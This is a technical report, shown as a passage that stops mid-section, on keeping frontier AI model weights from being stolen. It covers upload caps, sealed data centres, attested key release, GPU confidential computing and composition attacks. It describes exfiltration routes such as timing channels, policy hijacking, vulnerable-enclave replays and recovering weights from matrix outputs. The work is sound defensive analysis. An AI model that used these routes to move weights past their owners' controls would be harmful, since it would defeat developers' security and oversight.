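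Whether this is enough depends on how many tokens the model generates over its lifetime. A rule of thumb for training is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the trillion-parameter example would train on 20 trillion tokens. Redwood Research guesses that a lab's best model will generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it trained on, and perhaps far fewer, because a developer expecting heavier use would do better to spend more on training. If the model generates 20 trillion tokens, its uncompressed output takes up 42.5 terabytes, many times the size of the weights. At 0.1 bits per token, the output shrinks to 250 gigabytes, a quarter of the size of the weights but still two and a half times the size of a tenfold-compressed copy. So even with very good compression of the replies, the owner also has to keep the thief's share of the link small.

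Redwood estimates a 25% chance that upload limits can fairly cheaply stop anyone from taking the weights unless they defeat physical security, and a 60% chance that the limits are at least a useful line of defence. The author, Ryan Greenblatt, says he is not a security expert.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* is more hopeful because text generally compresses better than weights, which favours the defender. It suggests giving the most capable models the strictest limits. Such a model would answer questions in only a few bits, and a less capable gateway model would write the full text for the user. The cap would be much tighter, but the text would probably be worse, because the gateway has to write whatever those few bits don't convey.

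### What a bandwidth cap lets through

A cap on data leaving the building protects only large secrets, and an encryption key is small enough to get out almost at once. If an encrypted copy of the weights already exists outside the building, a thief who sends out the key has stolen the model. An owner who relies on the cap therefore has to keep encrypted copies inside too, or store their keys where the building's computers can't reach them. Owners who rely on a sealed chip or server always face this problem, because the weights reach the hardware through a host that may keep the encrypted file.

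In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) notes that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which makes it harder to protect than the weights. RAND has since identified 44 ways to attack such secrets and defined a separate set of five security levels for them.

Counting bits also doesn't catch everything that leaves. Someone who controls a computer inside could send information by varying the delay between messages, which adds no bits to the total. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses this in a related setting, where an outside auditor wants to check what a data centre has been computing. It proposes a tap on every wire that carries information out of the cluster and a gateway that removes signals hidden in timing, in the electrical or optical signal itself, and in network message headers. A building with a bandwidth cap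 would need something similar. An intruder who can't take the weights out might still use the model where it is, which Redwood Research considers less bad than theft but still capable of causing huge problems.

### What a larger boundary brings inside

The main attraction of sealing a whole building is that it can hold ordinary chips, and developers increasingly use several kinds. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) observes that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with its own security design, and that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. If the developer seals each chip or server instead, it has to evaluate each design separately and leave out any that fail. A cap on the building's outgoing link works the same way whichever chips are inside, and it limits the damage from flaws that nobody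 has found yet.

The drawback of a sealed building is that the developer has to trust everyone who can enter it. A technician with a storage device could carry the weights out in one visit, even if the cap on outgoing data works perfectly. Redwood Research imagines a concrete building with a single entrance, where staff work in groups of five, watch one another and are searched on the way out. Nothing physical would ever leave except the staff, so a faulty accelerator could not be sent back to its maker.

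A building also contains far more equipment and software than a chip, and Thiergart warns that every added complexity gives attackers more to exploit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the most advanced AI data centres as holding weights, proprietary algorithms and training data together, which makes them attractive targets for states and insiders.

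Staffing may be the hardest part. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that frontier engineers would not want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, that US security clearances take too long for the industry, and that strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. The SL5 draft eases the first problem by keeping most staff outside the Weight Enclaves. They can work over the wider protected network from an office in San Francisco, for example, but that office must also meet the SL5 physical rules. Thiergart also left open whether a developer could keep serving its models at SL5.

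RAND concludes that its design could not serve most users because it limits connectivity, fixes the software and restricts physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial provider that updates its serving software every few weeks would struggle with the fixed software even without the other limits. An emergency service could probably accept a model that changes rarely and can be reached only over a few controlled connections.

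An outsider will find a sealed building harder to check than a sealed chip, because there is no equivalent of a chip's signed attestation report for a building's walls or the honesty of its guards. Thiergart and colleagues would let a company's own security chief certify its facilities, but they question whether that provides meaningful assurance. Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a study of threats and gaps with basic recommendations, came out as a first public draft in July. For now, a reviewer could start with a list of every cable that leaves the building and the maximum speed of each.

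## Loading encrypted weights into verified hardware

An HSM is far too small to hold a large model's weights, but it has plenty of room for the key that decrypts them. The owner can leave the encrypted weights on ordinary storage and release the key only to a TEE that has proved what hardware it is and what software it runs. Engineers call this attested key release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design. (Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular.)

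### From storage to the accelerator

The design normally uses two keys. A 32-byte data key encrypts the weights, and a second key wraps the data key. The second key stays in a key service, which can hold it in a conventional HSM. On a server with Nvidia GPUs, loading a model goes like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with the data key, has the key service wrap the data key, and puts both results in cloud storage.
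2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE on its processor, with a loader program inside. The processor measures the program.
3. The virtual machine agrees session keys with the GPU, asks it for a signed report, and checks that it is genuine and runs known firmware.
4. The virtual machine generates a fresh key pair and puts the public half into its own attestation report, which the processor signs. It sends the report and the wrapped data key to the key service.
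5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its policy, the list of software versions that may have the key.
6. If they match, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the virtual machine's public key and sends it back.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

The host carries all these messages but can't read the data key, because only the virtual machine has the private half of the fresh key pair. The public half has to be inside the signed report, because otherwise the host could substitute its own public key and decrypt the reply.

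The key service can also require the GPU's report. Nvidia runs an attestation service that checks the GPU's and the processor's reports together before a workload receives any secrets. If the key service receives only the processor's report, the owner relies on the loader to reject a GPU that fails its check. That is reasonable if someone has read the loader's code, because the policy allows only that exact version.

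In this arrangement, the HSM protects the small key and the TEE protects the weights. The wrapping key can't be exported from the HSM, but the procedure exists to export the data key to the TEE. For the one-terabyte example model, the HSM handles 32 bytes each time a server starts and takes no part in producing answers. If the TEE fails an hour later, the HSM can't take the key back, and a stricter policy only prevents the next start. A reviewer who is told that a model's weights are "protected by an HSM" still needs to know what protects them after step 6.

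The HSM's log is still useful because it should contain only about one entry per server start, so an extra one stands out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except while a server is loading. But operators can't use the log to detect an attacker who forges a convincing attestation report, for example after physically attacking a processor, and requests the key at a plausible time.

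### Who controls the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service.

| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | It may already support checks on TEEs | The provider, or anyone who hijacks the owner's account, can get around the policy |
| The owner's own machine | An intruder in the cloud account can't edit the policy | The owner has to build a secure key service and validate attestation correctly |
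| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected boundary | Some TEEs have no permanent storage in which to keep the key |

The first option is the most convenient, but an intruder can defeat it without attacking any hardware. For example, someone who takes over a model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud can find the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, edit the key's policy to give themselves access, and ask the key service, whose HSM is still working correctly, to decrypt them.

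Only the third option meets RAND's condition for SL4, which requires the key to originate inside the TEE and stay there. That condition leaves no role for a separate HSM that releases the key, so the HSM analogy fits poorly. It also makes restarts harder. One workaround is a TEE that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory, but this adds other engineering problems.

### Mistakes the owner can add

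Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish flaws in the hardware and software an owner buys from risks that the owner's design introduces. The design risks arise in the service that runs the model, the procedure that encrypts the weights, and the environment where engineers build the loader.

An old version of the loader can be as dangerous as a malicious one. Suppose the owner finds a flaw in version 12 and deploys version 13, but forgets to remove version 12 from the policy. An intruder who controls the host can start version 12, which still passes attestation, let it fetch the key, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. They expect a well-designed loader to work for many models and seldom change. That may be optimistic if the loader includes a full model-serving package, since those change every few weeks.

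The policy also has to exclude TEEs in debug mode, which lets the host watch what happens inside. Nvidia's GPUs have a developer mode that keeps encryption on but opens the performance counters, which can reveal what the chip is doing. In normal confidential mode, the GPU accepts no work until someone marks it as ready, ideally after attestation. According to release notes from Nvidia (2025), a GPU in developer mode is already marked as ready. Attestation will fail in this mode, but an owner who skips it may not notice the problem.

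An attacker who controls the build server can add a function that exports the weights while the loader compiles, so reading the loader's source code isn't enough. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source separately and check that the results are identical. The loader's code can be public, but it must not contain secrets, because anyone who obtains the program file can reverse-engineer it.

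Ciphers have limits on how much data one key can safely protect. HSM owners rarely encounter these limits, but model weights are large enough to make them a problem. AES-GCM, a common choice, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in a single message, so the example model needs at least 15 messages. Each message needs its own starting value, because reusing one under the same key would seriously weaken the encryption. Each time the same weights are re-encrypted with that key, the data also counts toward the key's limit.

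A thief can copy the encrypted weights now and decrypt them later if the key service leaks the key or new codebreaking methods break the encryption.

### How Nvidia's GPUs hold the weights

Nvidia introduced confidential computing in its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300. Unlike the modified Ascend accelerator, these GPUs rely on a confidential virtual machine, running on an Intel or AMD processor, that handles the unencrypted weights before the GPU does.

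*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) uses patents, driver code and intercepted traffic to work out how the H100's protection operates, because Nvidia publishes few details. In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside a compute protected region of its memory for the weights, users' questions and working data. A firewall stops the host from reading this region. Once a computing engine has accessed the region, the hardware stops that engine from accessing memory outside it. Copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first.

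The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and tried to read every register address, about 4.2 million. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values. The researchers could not tell what most of these registers were for, and they asked Nvidia to explain why the registers have to stay visible.

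Weights reach the protected region through a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The virtual machine encrypts a piece of the weights with a session key and puts it in the buffer. A copy engine fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Each side counts the messages, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host resends it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a faster alternative for Blackwell that encrypts the link and needs no buffer, provided the processor also supports it.

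Gu and colleagues could not confirm that the GPU encrypts this traffic, because the part of Nvidia's software that moves weights is closed source. Two later performance studies make it very likely that it does. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU to the processor and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption routine. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) disabled the processor's encryption instructions, and the combined transfer speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes a second, which would make little sense if the data travelled unencrypted.

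Some information leaks around the encrypted traffic. Gu and colleagues found that the headers of driver commands stay readable in shared memory, and that a hostile host could change them to reorder, repeat or drop commands. How long larger transfers take also reveals something about their size. The researchers did not obtain the weights this way, but their findings weaken the claim that the host can neither observe nor influence the work.

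A large model also needs protected links between GPUs. On Hopper, Nvidia's multi-GPU mode gives all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine but leaves the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between them, unencrypted. Eight 80-gigabyte H100s also couldn't hold the example model. Blackwell encrypts NVLink and supports up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this eight-GPU mode in August 2025, but Nvidia's driver release that month still supported only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s. A reviewer should therefore ask for the driver version as well as the chip's name.

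### Whether the weights in HBM are encrypted

Published descriptions disagree on whether weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do, as well as on the links. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters, likewise describes Nvidia's mode as extending memory encryption to the GPU. Yin and Wang instead describe the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as holding unencrypted weights behind an access-control barrier, as does *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026).

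Nvidia puts the H100's encryption engines on the paths into and out of the GPU and leaves the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted. Gu and colleagues describe data in device memory as plaintext while the GPU works on it. Nvidia considers HBM safe from common probing tools because it sits inside the chip's package.

The evidence for the B200 and B300 is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Nvidia states in its 2025 release notes that one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips, but does not say this about the B200. The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7 memory, which sits outside the GPU's package, where a probe can reach it more easily. Yin and Wang's description of the B300 relies on the H100 study by Gu and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

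| | H100 and H200 | B200 and B300 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the processor | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | None |
| Weights in GPU memory | Plaintext behind a firewall | Very probably the same | Encrypted |

Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would slow every read of the weights too much. The RTX PRO 6000 does encrypt its memory traffic, but its memory is slower than HBM, and the slowdown might be greater on a B200. For now, anyone who gets past the firewall, by exploiting a firmware flaw or probing inside the package, will find usable weights. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin racks encrypt "every bus", but it's unclear whether that includes data inside their HBM.

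### The part of a B300 server that a tenant can't check

A B300 server connects eight GPUs through two switches. Its operator can assign the GPUs to customers in groups of one, two, four or eight. Four of these GPUs together have about 1.15 terabytes of usable memory, so the example model would just fit in half a server. A program on the host, called Fabric Manager, sets up the groups and configures how the switches route traffic.

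Yin and Wang tested this arrangement. Two customers with two GPUs each could run at the same time, and each saw only their own GPUs. A customer could verify the processor's TEE, each GPU's attestation report, and the health and layout of the connections as seen from inside the virtual machine. But no signed evidence covered the Fabric Manager program, its settings, or the switches' routing tables. The customer has to trust the host for these, although the rest of the design assumes the host is hostile.

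Yin and Wang did not demonstrate an attack through this gap. NVLink encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, and in normal use the GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results rather than weights. But GPUs can read one another's memory over NVLink, so the routing helps determine which chips can reach the weights. An owner who can't verify the routing must rely entirely on the encryption and the GPUs' access checks.

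Hopper has the opposite weakness. Nvidia's attestation for its eight-GPU mode covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. To close the attestation gap on B300s, Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can be attested.

### Whom the owner still has to trust

With attestation, the owner doesn't have to trust the cloud operator but must still trust the companies that make and vouch for the hardware. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a commercial service built this way, lists what customers must trust to keep their prompts private. The list includes the makers of the processor and GPU, Intel's attestation service, and the pipeline that builds the software, but excludes the cloud provider and Cohere itself. A model owner would need nearly the same list, plus whoever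 can edit the key policy.

Intel or AMD could vouch for a virtual machine that isn't isolated. Nvidia has even more influence over the evidence, because it puts the identity key into each GPU, signs the firmware, publishes the measurements that count as good, and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. If Nvidia signed firmware with a hidden way to read the protected region, and listed its measurement as good, every check would pass. An intruder who controlled Nvidia's signing systems could do the same.

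Owners can limit this risk by approving specific firmware versions themselves, so a malicious update doesn't automatically receive the key. That won't help if the approved version already contains the flaw. Cohere acknowledges that some of the firmware is closed source, so customers can't inspect what an approved version does. HSM buyers also have to trust a manufacturer, though an HSM's firmware is much smaller and does far less.

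A key-policy owner who can single-handedly add a measurement to the policy can release the key to any program they like, without exploiting a hidden flaw. RAND's rule that two people approve sensitive changes should therefore apply to the policy as well as to the code.

### Accelerators without these protections

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as the generations that support confidential computing. The A100 and older Nvidia GPUs lack the full mode, and so does Huawei's Ascend 910A as shipped. Nvidia's scheme doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so an owner who uses them needs evidence from Google or Amazon that the chip isolates the weights, encrypts its links and can attest to both. A confidential virtual machine on the host can't replace these protections, because the weights have to leave it to reach the accelerator.

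Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a workaround for accelerators without their own TEE, in which the processor or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) allows only the TEE to use the accelerator. They warn that this is "not airtight" because the weights cross the link to the accelerator unencrypted. The workaround also depends on other protections in the accelerator, such as a way to switch off debugging.

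### Lending a model to someone who can't be trusted with it

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security built a working example of a model sealed on someone else's machine. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a custodian who owns a powerful model and a borrower who wants to run it on their own infrastructure. If the custodian sent the files unprotected, the borrower could copy the weights without anyone noticing.

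The demonstration put the model in an enclave protected by SGX, a TEE built into some Intel processors. The borrower could use the model but had no direct access to its weights. The custodian received trustworthy reports of how much computing the borrower did, and had an off-switch that the borrower couldn't remove. The off-switch can stop a model that is already running, which attested key release alone can't do because withholding the key only prevents a model from starting.

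The model ran entirely on Intel processors, which avoided any difficulties with GPU links and memory but made it too slow for serious use. The Future of Life Institute also said that some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Such attacks matter more here than in a cloud because the seal has to keep out the borrower, who has the machine in their own building. The institute suggests that a country such as the United States could one day lease advanced models to its allies this way, which would give each ally unlimited time alone with the hardware.

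## Preventing permitted operations from revealing the weights

Software still has to use the weights once they are inside verified hardware, and some of its ordinary functions could reveal them. HSM designers have known about this kind of problem for more than 20 years. *A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes* (Stanley-Oakes, 2018) traces the research to Bond and Anderson, who in 2001 described attacks on cash machines and prepayment utility meters that worked by "presenting valid commands to the security processor, but in an unexpected sequence".

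### Two harmless functions and one exposed key

Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, applied this idea to the standard HSM interface. One of the attacks combines key wrapping with ordinary decryption. If a key $K$ may do both, a user can wrap a protected key $T$ under $K$ and then have the device decrypt the result as if it were ordinary data:

$$D_K(E_K(T)) = T$$

The device follows its rules at every step. It refuses any direct request to read $T$, but its decryption function cannot detect that the data it is decrypting is a key. The flaw is that the same key can both encrypt other keys and decrypt data, so the second operation undoes the first.

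This works only on a key that the device is allowed to wrap, so setting `CKA_EXTRACTABLE` to false prevents it. But Clulow also found combinations of operations that could expose unextractable keys, despite the standard's guarantee. They used functions that derive new keys from an existing key and some known data. Encrypting the same text with many of these related keys and comparing the results made the original key much easier to find by trial and error. For the short DES keys still in use then, a search of the necessary size took 22 hours on a machine that cost about $1,000.

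Many manufacturers still had these problems seven years later. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues, 2010) describes Tookan, a tool that works out which functions a device supports, searches a model of the device for a sequence of calls that would expose a protected key, and tries that sequence on the real device. Tookan extracted protected keys from 9 of 17 commercial devices, and the other 8 had severely restricted functions. According to secgroup, the security research group in Venice that published the detailed results, every device that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable. The tests covered USB tokens and smartcards, so they provide little evidence about the large HSMs in data centres.

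On six of the devices that secgroup lists, the first successful attack was to request the value of a sensitive key, which the device returned even though the standard forbids it. A reviewer therefore has to test the real device as well as read its documentation.

The fix is to restrict which roles one key may have. secgroup tried three rules on a software token:

- No key may have both the wrapping and the decryption role.
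- Nobody may change a key's roles later.
- A wrapped key carries a record of its roles, so nobody can import it again under different ones.

Each rule alone stopped only one version of the attack, so the token needed all three. The third rule also departs from the standard, under which a wrapped key contains only the encrypted key. Bortolozzo and colleagues therefore proposed a configuration that keeps the standard format and limits what an imported key can be used for.

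Even this fix was fragile. Caml Crush, a program that sits in front of an HSM and rejects dangerous requests, adopted the configuration but also let keys produce authentication codes, short tags that show whether anyone has altered a message. Stanley-Oakes showed that this addition let the same key both encrypt and authenticate data, which is unsafe with some algorithms, and then proved that a corrected configuration was secure, about 15 years after Clulow's paper. A function that is safe by itself can make a safe set of functions unsafe, so someone has to re-examine the whole set whenever a function is added.

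### Why an accelerator is harder to restrict

An HSM offers a fixed set of functions, but an accelerator runs whatever program its software sends. Many of those programs legitimately move weights or data derived from them. They copy memory between chips, save checkpoints (copies of the weights from which work can resume) and return intermediate values to engineers who want to see what the model is doing.

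Basic algebra shows why intermediate values are sensitive. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying inputs by matrices of weights. If $W$ is one such matrix, and someone can choose the inputs $X$ and read the results $Y$, then

$$Y = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

as long as $X$ has an inverse. Multiplying matrices and returning results are both everyday operations, but together they can reveal the weights exactly. Ordinary questions to the model reveal much less, because the user sees only what comes out after many layers.

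Combining permitted operations like this is a composition attack. Thiergart and colleagues write that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. Their SL5 draft requires developers to ensure that a compromised host cannot exploit approved workloads in this way.

Who can attempt such an attack depends on the design. With Huawei's Ascend accelerator, the host writes the list of operations, so a hostile host could attempt the attack directly. With Nvidia's GPUs, software inside the confidential virtual machine writes the list, so an attacker would normally have to take over that software first. However, Gu and colleagues found that a hostile host could reorder, repeat or drop some of that software's commands.

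### Accepting only an approved sequence

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, and their example is Ascend-CC, the modified Ascend accelerator. Dhar and colleagues designed its check like this:

1. The model's owner computes an authentication code over the model's programs, in order, using the key shared with the accelerator.
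2. The host loads the encrypted model and queues a list of tasks. Each task points to the address of a program in the accelerator's memory.
3. The host sends these addresses to the user. The user returns an authentication code for the addresses and another for the owner's code, both made with the user's own key.
4. The host gives the order to run, and the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the task queue as well as to the model.
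5. The accelerator recomputes the code for the addresses in the queue and stops if it differs from the user's.
6. The accelerator decrypts the programs one by one, checks each of them, and recomputes the code for the whole sequence. Only if everything matches does it decrypt the weights.

If the host adds, removes or reorders a task, or points it at a different program, the weights stay encrypted. The accelerator also records which memory the host filled and will not copy that memory back. Otherwise the host could retrieve the weights by giving their location as the location of the result.

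Of the 13 earlier systems that Dhar and colleagues compared, only Graviton checked tasks. It checked them one at a time, so it couldn't detect a harmful combination of tasks.

A match shows that the owner approved the sequence, but the sequence may still leak the weights. Dhar and colleagues support their design with an informal security analysis rather than a proof. The codes cover the programs and their order, but each task also lists the addresses of its data, so a reviewer should ask whether the host can change those addresses.

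The owner also has to know the sequence in advance. PyTorch, a widely used software package for building models, can compile a whole model before running it or send each operation as the program reaches it. Approving a sequence makes sense for a compiled model, but if operations arrive one at a time, the accelerator has to approve each without knowing what will follow.

### Using fewer, larger programs

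The other remedy leaves an attacker fewer pieces to combine. A model normally needs many kernels, which are programs that run on an accelerator, for each token. Asad and Grunseid's simplified 36-layer test model launched about 181 kernels for every step of text generation. Between launches, intermediate results stay in memory while software selects the next kernel.

A fused kernel does the work of several smaller ones. Thiergart and colleagues propose allowing only fused kernels that have been verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. Ideally, a single program would take in an encrypted question and return an encrypted answer. Developers could do this without the accelerator's manufacturer, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that it may make the developers' software more complex. Developers already record many kernel launches as one "graph" to save time, but this adds little security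 because the software that records the graph still controls what goes into it.

Testing can't cover every combination. With only 10 approved programs, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of 20 steps. A proof can cover them all if it shows that each program preserves a safe condition. Let $S$ be the set of all states of the machine in which nobody outside the protected memory can read or work out the weights. If every approved program $p$ satisfies

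$$s \in S \;\Rightarrow\; p(s) \in S$$

then any sequence that starts in a safe state also ends in one, however long it is.

The hard part is defining $S$, because a rule that nothing outside the hardware may depend on the weights would also forbid the model's answers. A workable rule has to list exactly what may leave, such as one token ID per step, and other controls have to limit what someone can learn from the answers. If the developer later wants a program that saves checkpoints, the rule may have to be loosened, and every earlier proof would then need to be checked again.

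### Signed code and formal proof

Neither remedy helps if the accelerator can also run unapproved code. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want accelerators in a Weight Enclave to check a signature on all code before running it, including the firmware and the program for each operation. Some serving software compiles new programs while it runs, so its developers would have to compile and sign every version in advance.

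A signature shows who approved a program but not what the program does. It also remains valid until someone revokes it, so a debugging tool that an engineer signed for one afternoon's work could enable an attack a year later. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for continuous attestation and tamper-evident logs, which would at least help investigators find out which programs ran.

Formal verification could provide the evidence that a signature does not. RAND's 2026 design for a secure data centre uses minimal, purpose-built features and applies formal methods to the components that need the most assurance. Keeping those components small makes proofs much more practical, but it is also part of the reason the design's software is fixed.

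RAND has also funded a trial of AI-assisted verification. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the plan, in which Galois and the company Math, Inc. aim to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up connections for WireGuard, an encrypted networking tool. If they succeed, they will have a machine-checked proof that the code follows its protocol and handles memory safely, and will have produced it faster than Galois considers feasible with traditional methods.

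A program of 1,200 lines is closer in size to a small gateway than to a full package for serving models. But if AI makes proofs easy to produce, size may soon matter less than deciding what to prove. WireGuard's code can be checked against a protocol specification, while nobody has settled what counts as a leak from a sealed model.

### What developers give up

Developers lose tools they use every day when an Nvidia GPU is switched to confidential mode. Nvidia's *Known Issues* states that profiling, which shows where a program spends its time, doesn't work in any confidential computing mode. In the eight-GPU mode for Hopper, Nvidia's release notes also rule out developer tools and a feature that lets separate processes share GPU memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the switch as seamless for end users, which may be true for someone running a finished model.

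Asad and Grunseid met these limits when measuring performance. The usual GPU timers sometimes gave negative durations, because Nvidia restricts fine timing to prevent side channels. This also makes automatic tuning unreliable when it times each version of a program to pick the fastest. Nvidia's profiler started normally but switched off its GPU tracing. To time individual launches, they had to put the GPU in debug mode, which added delays, so they took their speed results from separate runs. They present this as advice on benchmarking rather than as a problem for finished services.

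Nvidia disabled these tools deliberately, which helps an owner who wants sealed weights, because a debugger that can display any part of memory can also display the weights. Developers still have to do the tasks they used these tools for, so each task needs an approved alternative. Possible alternatives are below, and some need more new procedures than others.

| Work | What the seal takes away | Possible approved route |
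|---|---|---|
| Improving speed | Profilers and fine timers | Tune on an unsealed machine, using random numbers in place of the weights |
| Debugging | Inspecting memory and taking snapshots of it | Reproduce the fault with a less valuable model, or use a signed tool that returns a short, fixed report |
| Interpretability research | Free access to weights and intermediate values | Run signed experiments inside and release only combined results |
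| New serving code | Running it immediately | Test, review and sign it before it enters |

Random weights should work well for most speed tuning, since multiplying two numbers takes about the same time whatever their values. They work less well for models that use different parameters for different tokens, because random weights will change which parameters are used. They also won't reproduce a fault that depends on the real values.

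Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, is probably the hardest to accommodate. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a researcher records 10,000 two-byte values at each. Each token then produces 2 megabytes of data, so half a million tokens produce a terabyte, as much as the example model's weights. These intermediate values can also help someone reconstruct the weights.

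Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding in Weight Enclaves, so a researcher who usually looks at one result and immediately tries something else would have to get each new experiment tested and signed. The draft allows rapid prototyping on less sensitive models, which can stay outside the enclaves, so researchers could develop their methods on those first. Training code changes even more often, which would put more pressure on the signing process.

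That pressure is a security risk because a team tired of waiting might sign one general tool that runs any script it receives. The tool could then carry out every combination the restrictions were meant to prevent. A reviewer should ask for the complete list of signed programs and look first for any that accept code as input.

### Making copied memory harder to use

Restricting operations doesn't help if someone copies the accelerator's memory without using the approved software. CloakLM (Jain et al., June 2026) is meant to make such a copy less useful. It is aimed at attackers who get raw data from another customer's machine, from another GPU on the same interconnect, or from a device tapping the connection between host and GPU.

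Raw memory is normally easy to interpret because PyTorch and vLLM, a common package for serving models, put weights in large continuous blocks in a predictable order. CloakLM uses software to shuffle weights within and between layers and scatter the memory pages that hold them. It also shapes the traffic between host and GPU to reduce how much an attacker can extract from it. The model's own software can still read the weights in their proper order, through the same kind of address translation that computers use for all memory.

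Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Llama and Qwen models. They report near-native speed and strong resistance to attackers who tap the host's link or copy GPU memory. CloakLM needs no new hardware and can run alongside confidential computing, where it could help protect weights stored unencrypted in HBM.

But Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The thief still gets the actual numbers and has to work out how they fit together. CloakLM also doesn't protect against someone who controls the serving system's host operating system, hypervisor or firmware, or who can read the map from logical addresses to physical ones. That map is small. The example model's terabyte divides into 500,000 pages of 2 megabytes each, and a list of their order takes up only about a megabyte. An attacker could send it out over a link capped at 1 megabit a second in about ten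 seconds.

CloakLM doesn't stop composition attacks either, because the attacker combines permitted operations through the model's own software, which puts the weights back in order.

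## Protecting the hardware against physical attack

Software restrictions do little to stop someone who can open the machine. HSM makers expect attackers to try opening the case, so they make it part of the security system.

### Inside the case of an HSM

In a typical high-grade HSM, the processor and memory sit on a small board wrapped in a tamper-detecting mesh, a flexible film printed with fine conductive tracks. The maker often sets the wrapped board in hard resin. A monitoring circuit passes a small current through the tracks. Drilling, cutting or peeling the film breaks a track or connects two of them, which the circuit detects.

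Sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. Memory chips hold their contents longer without power when they are very cold, so an attacker might freeze the device before cutting the power. A temperature sensor guards against this. Voltage sensors detect attempts to make the processor malfunction by disturbing its power supply. Some devices also detect X-rays, which an attacker could use to look for a way through the mesh.

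The master key, which decrypts everything else in the device, sits in a small battery-powered memory. When a sensor trips, the circuit erases that memory. The battery also keeps the mesh and sensors working while the device is unplugged, such as during shipping or after a theft. The key is also lost if the battery runs out.

This design suits a device that is small and cool. The film and resin trap heat, but the board inside produces little, and only a few power and data lines have to pass through the mesh. Owners also have no reason to open the device, because they replace a faulty HSM and restore the keys from a spare.

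### Why an accelerator server doesn't fit in that case

An Nvidia B200 can draw about a kilowatt, and a server with eight of them can draw about 14 kilowatts, some 170 times as much as the Thales Luna appliance. Makers cool the densest racks with liquid. A sealed case would need openings for coolant pipes, power cables and network links, and an attacker could start at any of them.

Technicians also replace memory modules, power supplies, cables and whole accelerators, so a server that erased itself whenever its lid was opened would do so at each repair. Some repairs change the chip itself. When a memory channel fails on certain Hopper GPUs, Nvidia can keep the GPU in service by blowing fuses that permanently disable the channel. This changes the measurements that the GPU reports, and with some older drivers attestation then fails. Nvidia stresses that such a failure is not a security vulnerability,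 but an operator who sees enough harmless failures may start to ignore them all.

A B200 could erase the weights in about 23 milliseconds by overwriting all 183 gigabytes of its HBM at roughly 8 terabytes a second. It needs power and a working clock to do this, though, and an attacker will try to stop those first. An accelerator that kept its HBM encrypted would need to erase only a 32-byte key, as an HSM does, but the B200 very probably holds the weights in plaintext.

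### Three attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on servers whose processors had working TEEs. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. Everything the processor stores in main memory crosses that connection, and data that belongs to a TEE is encrypted when it does.

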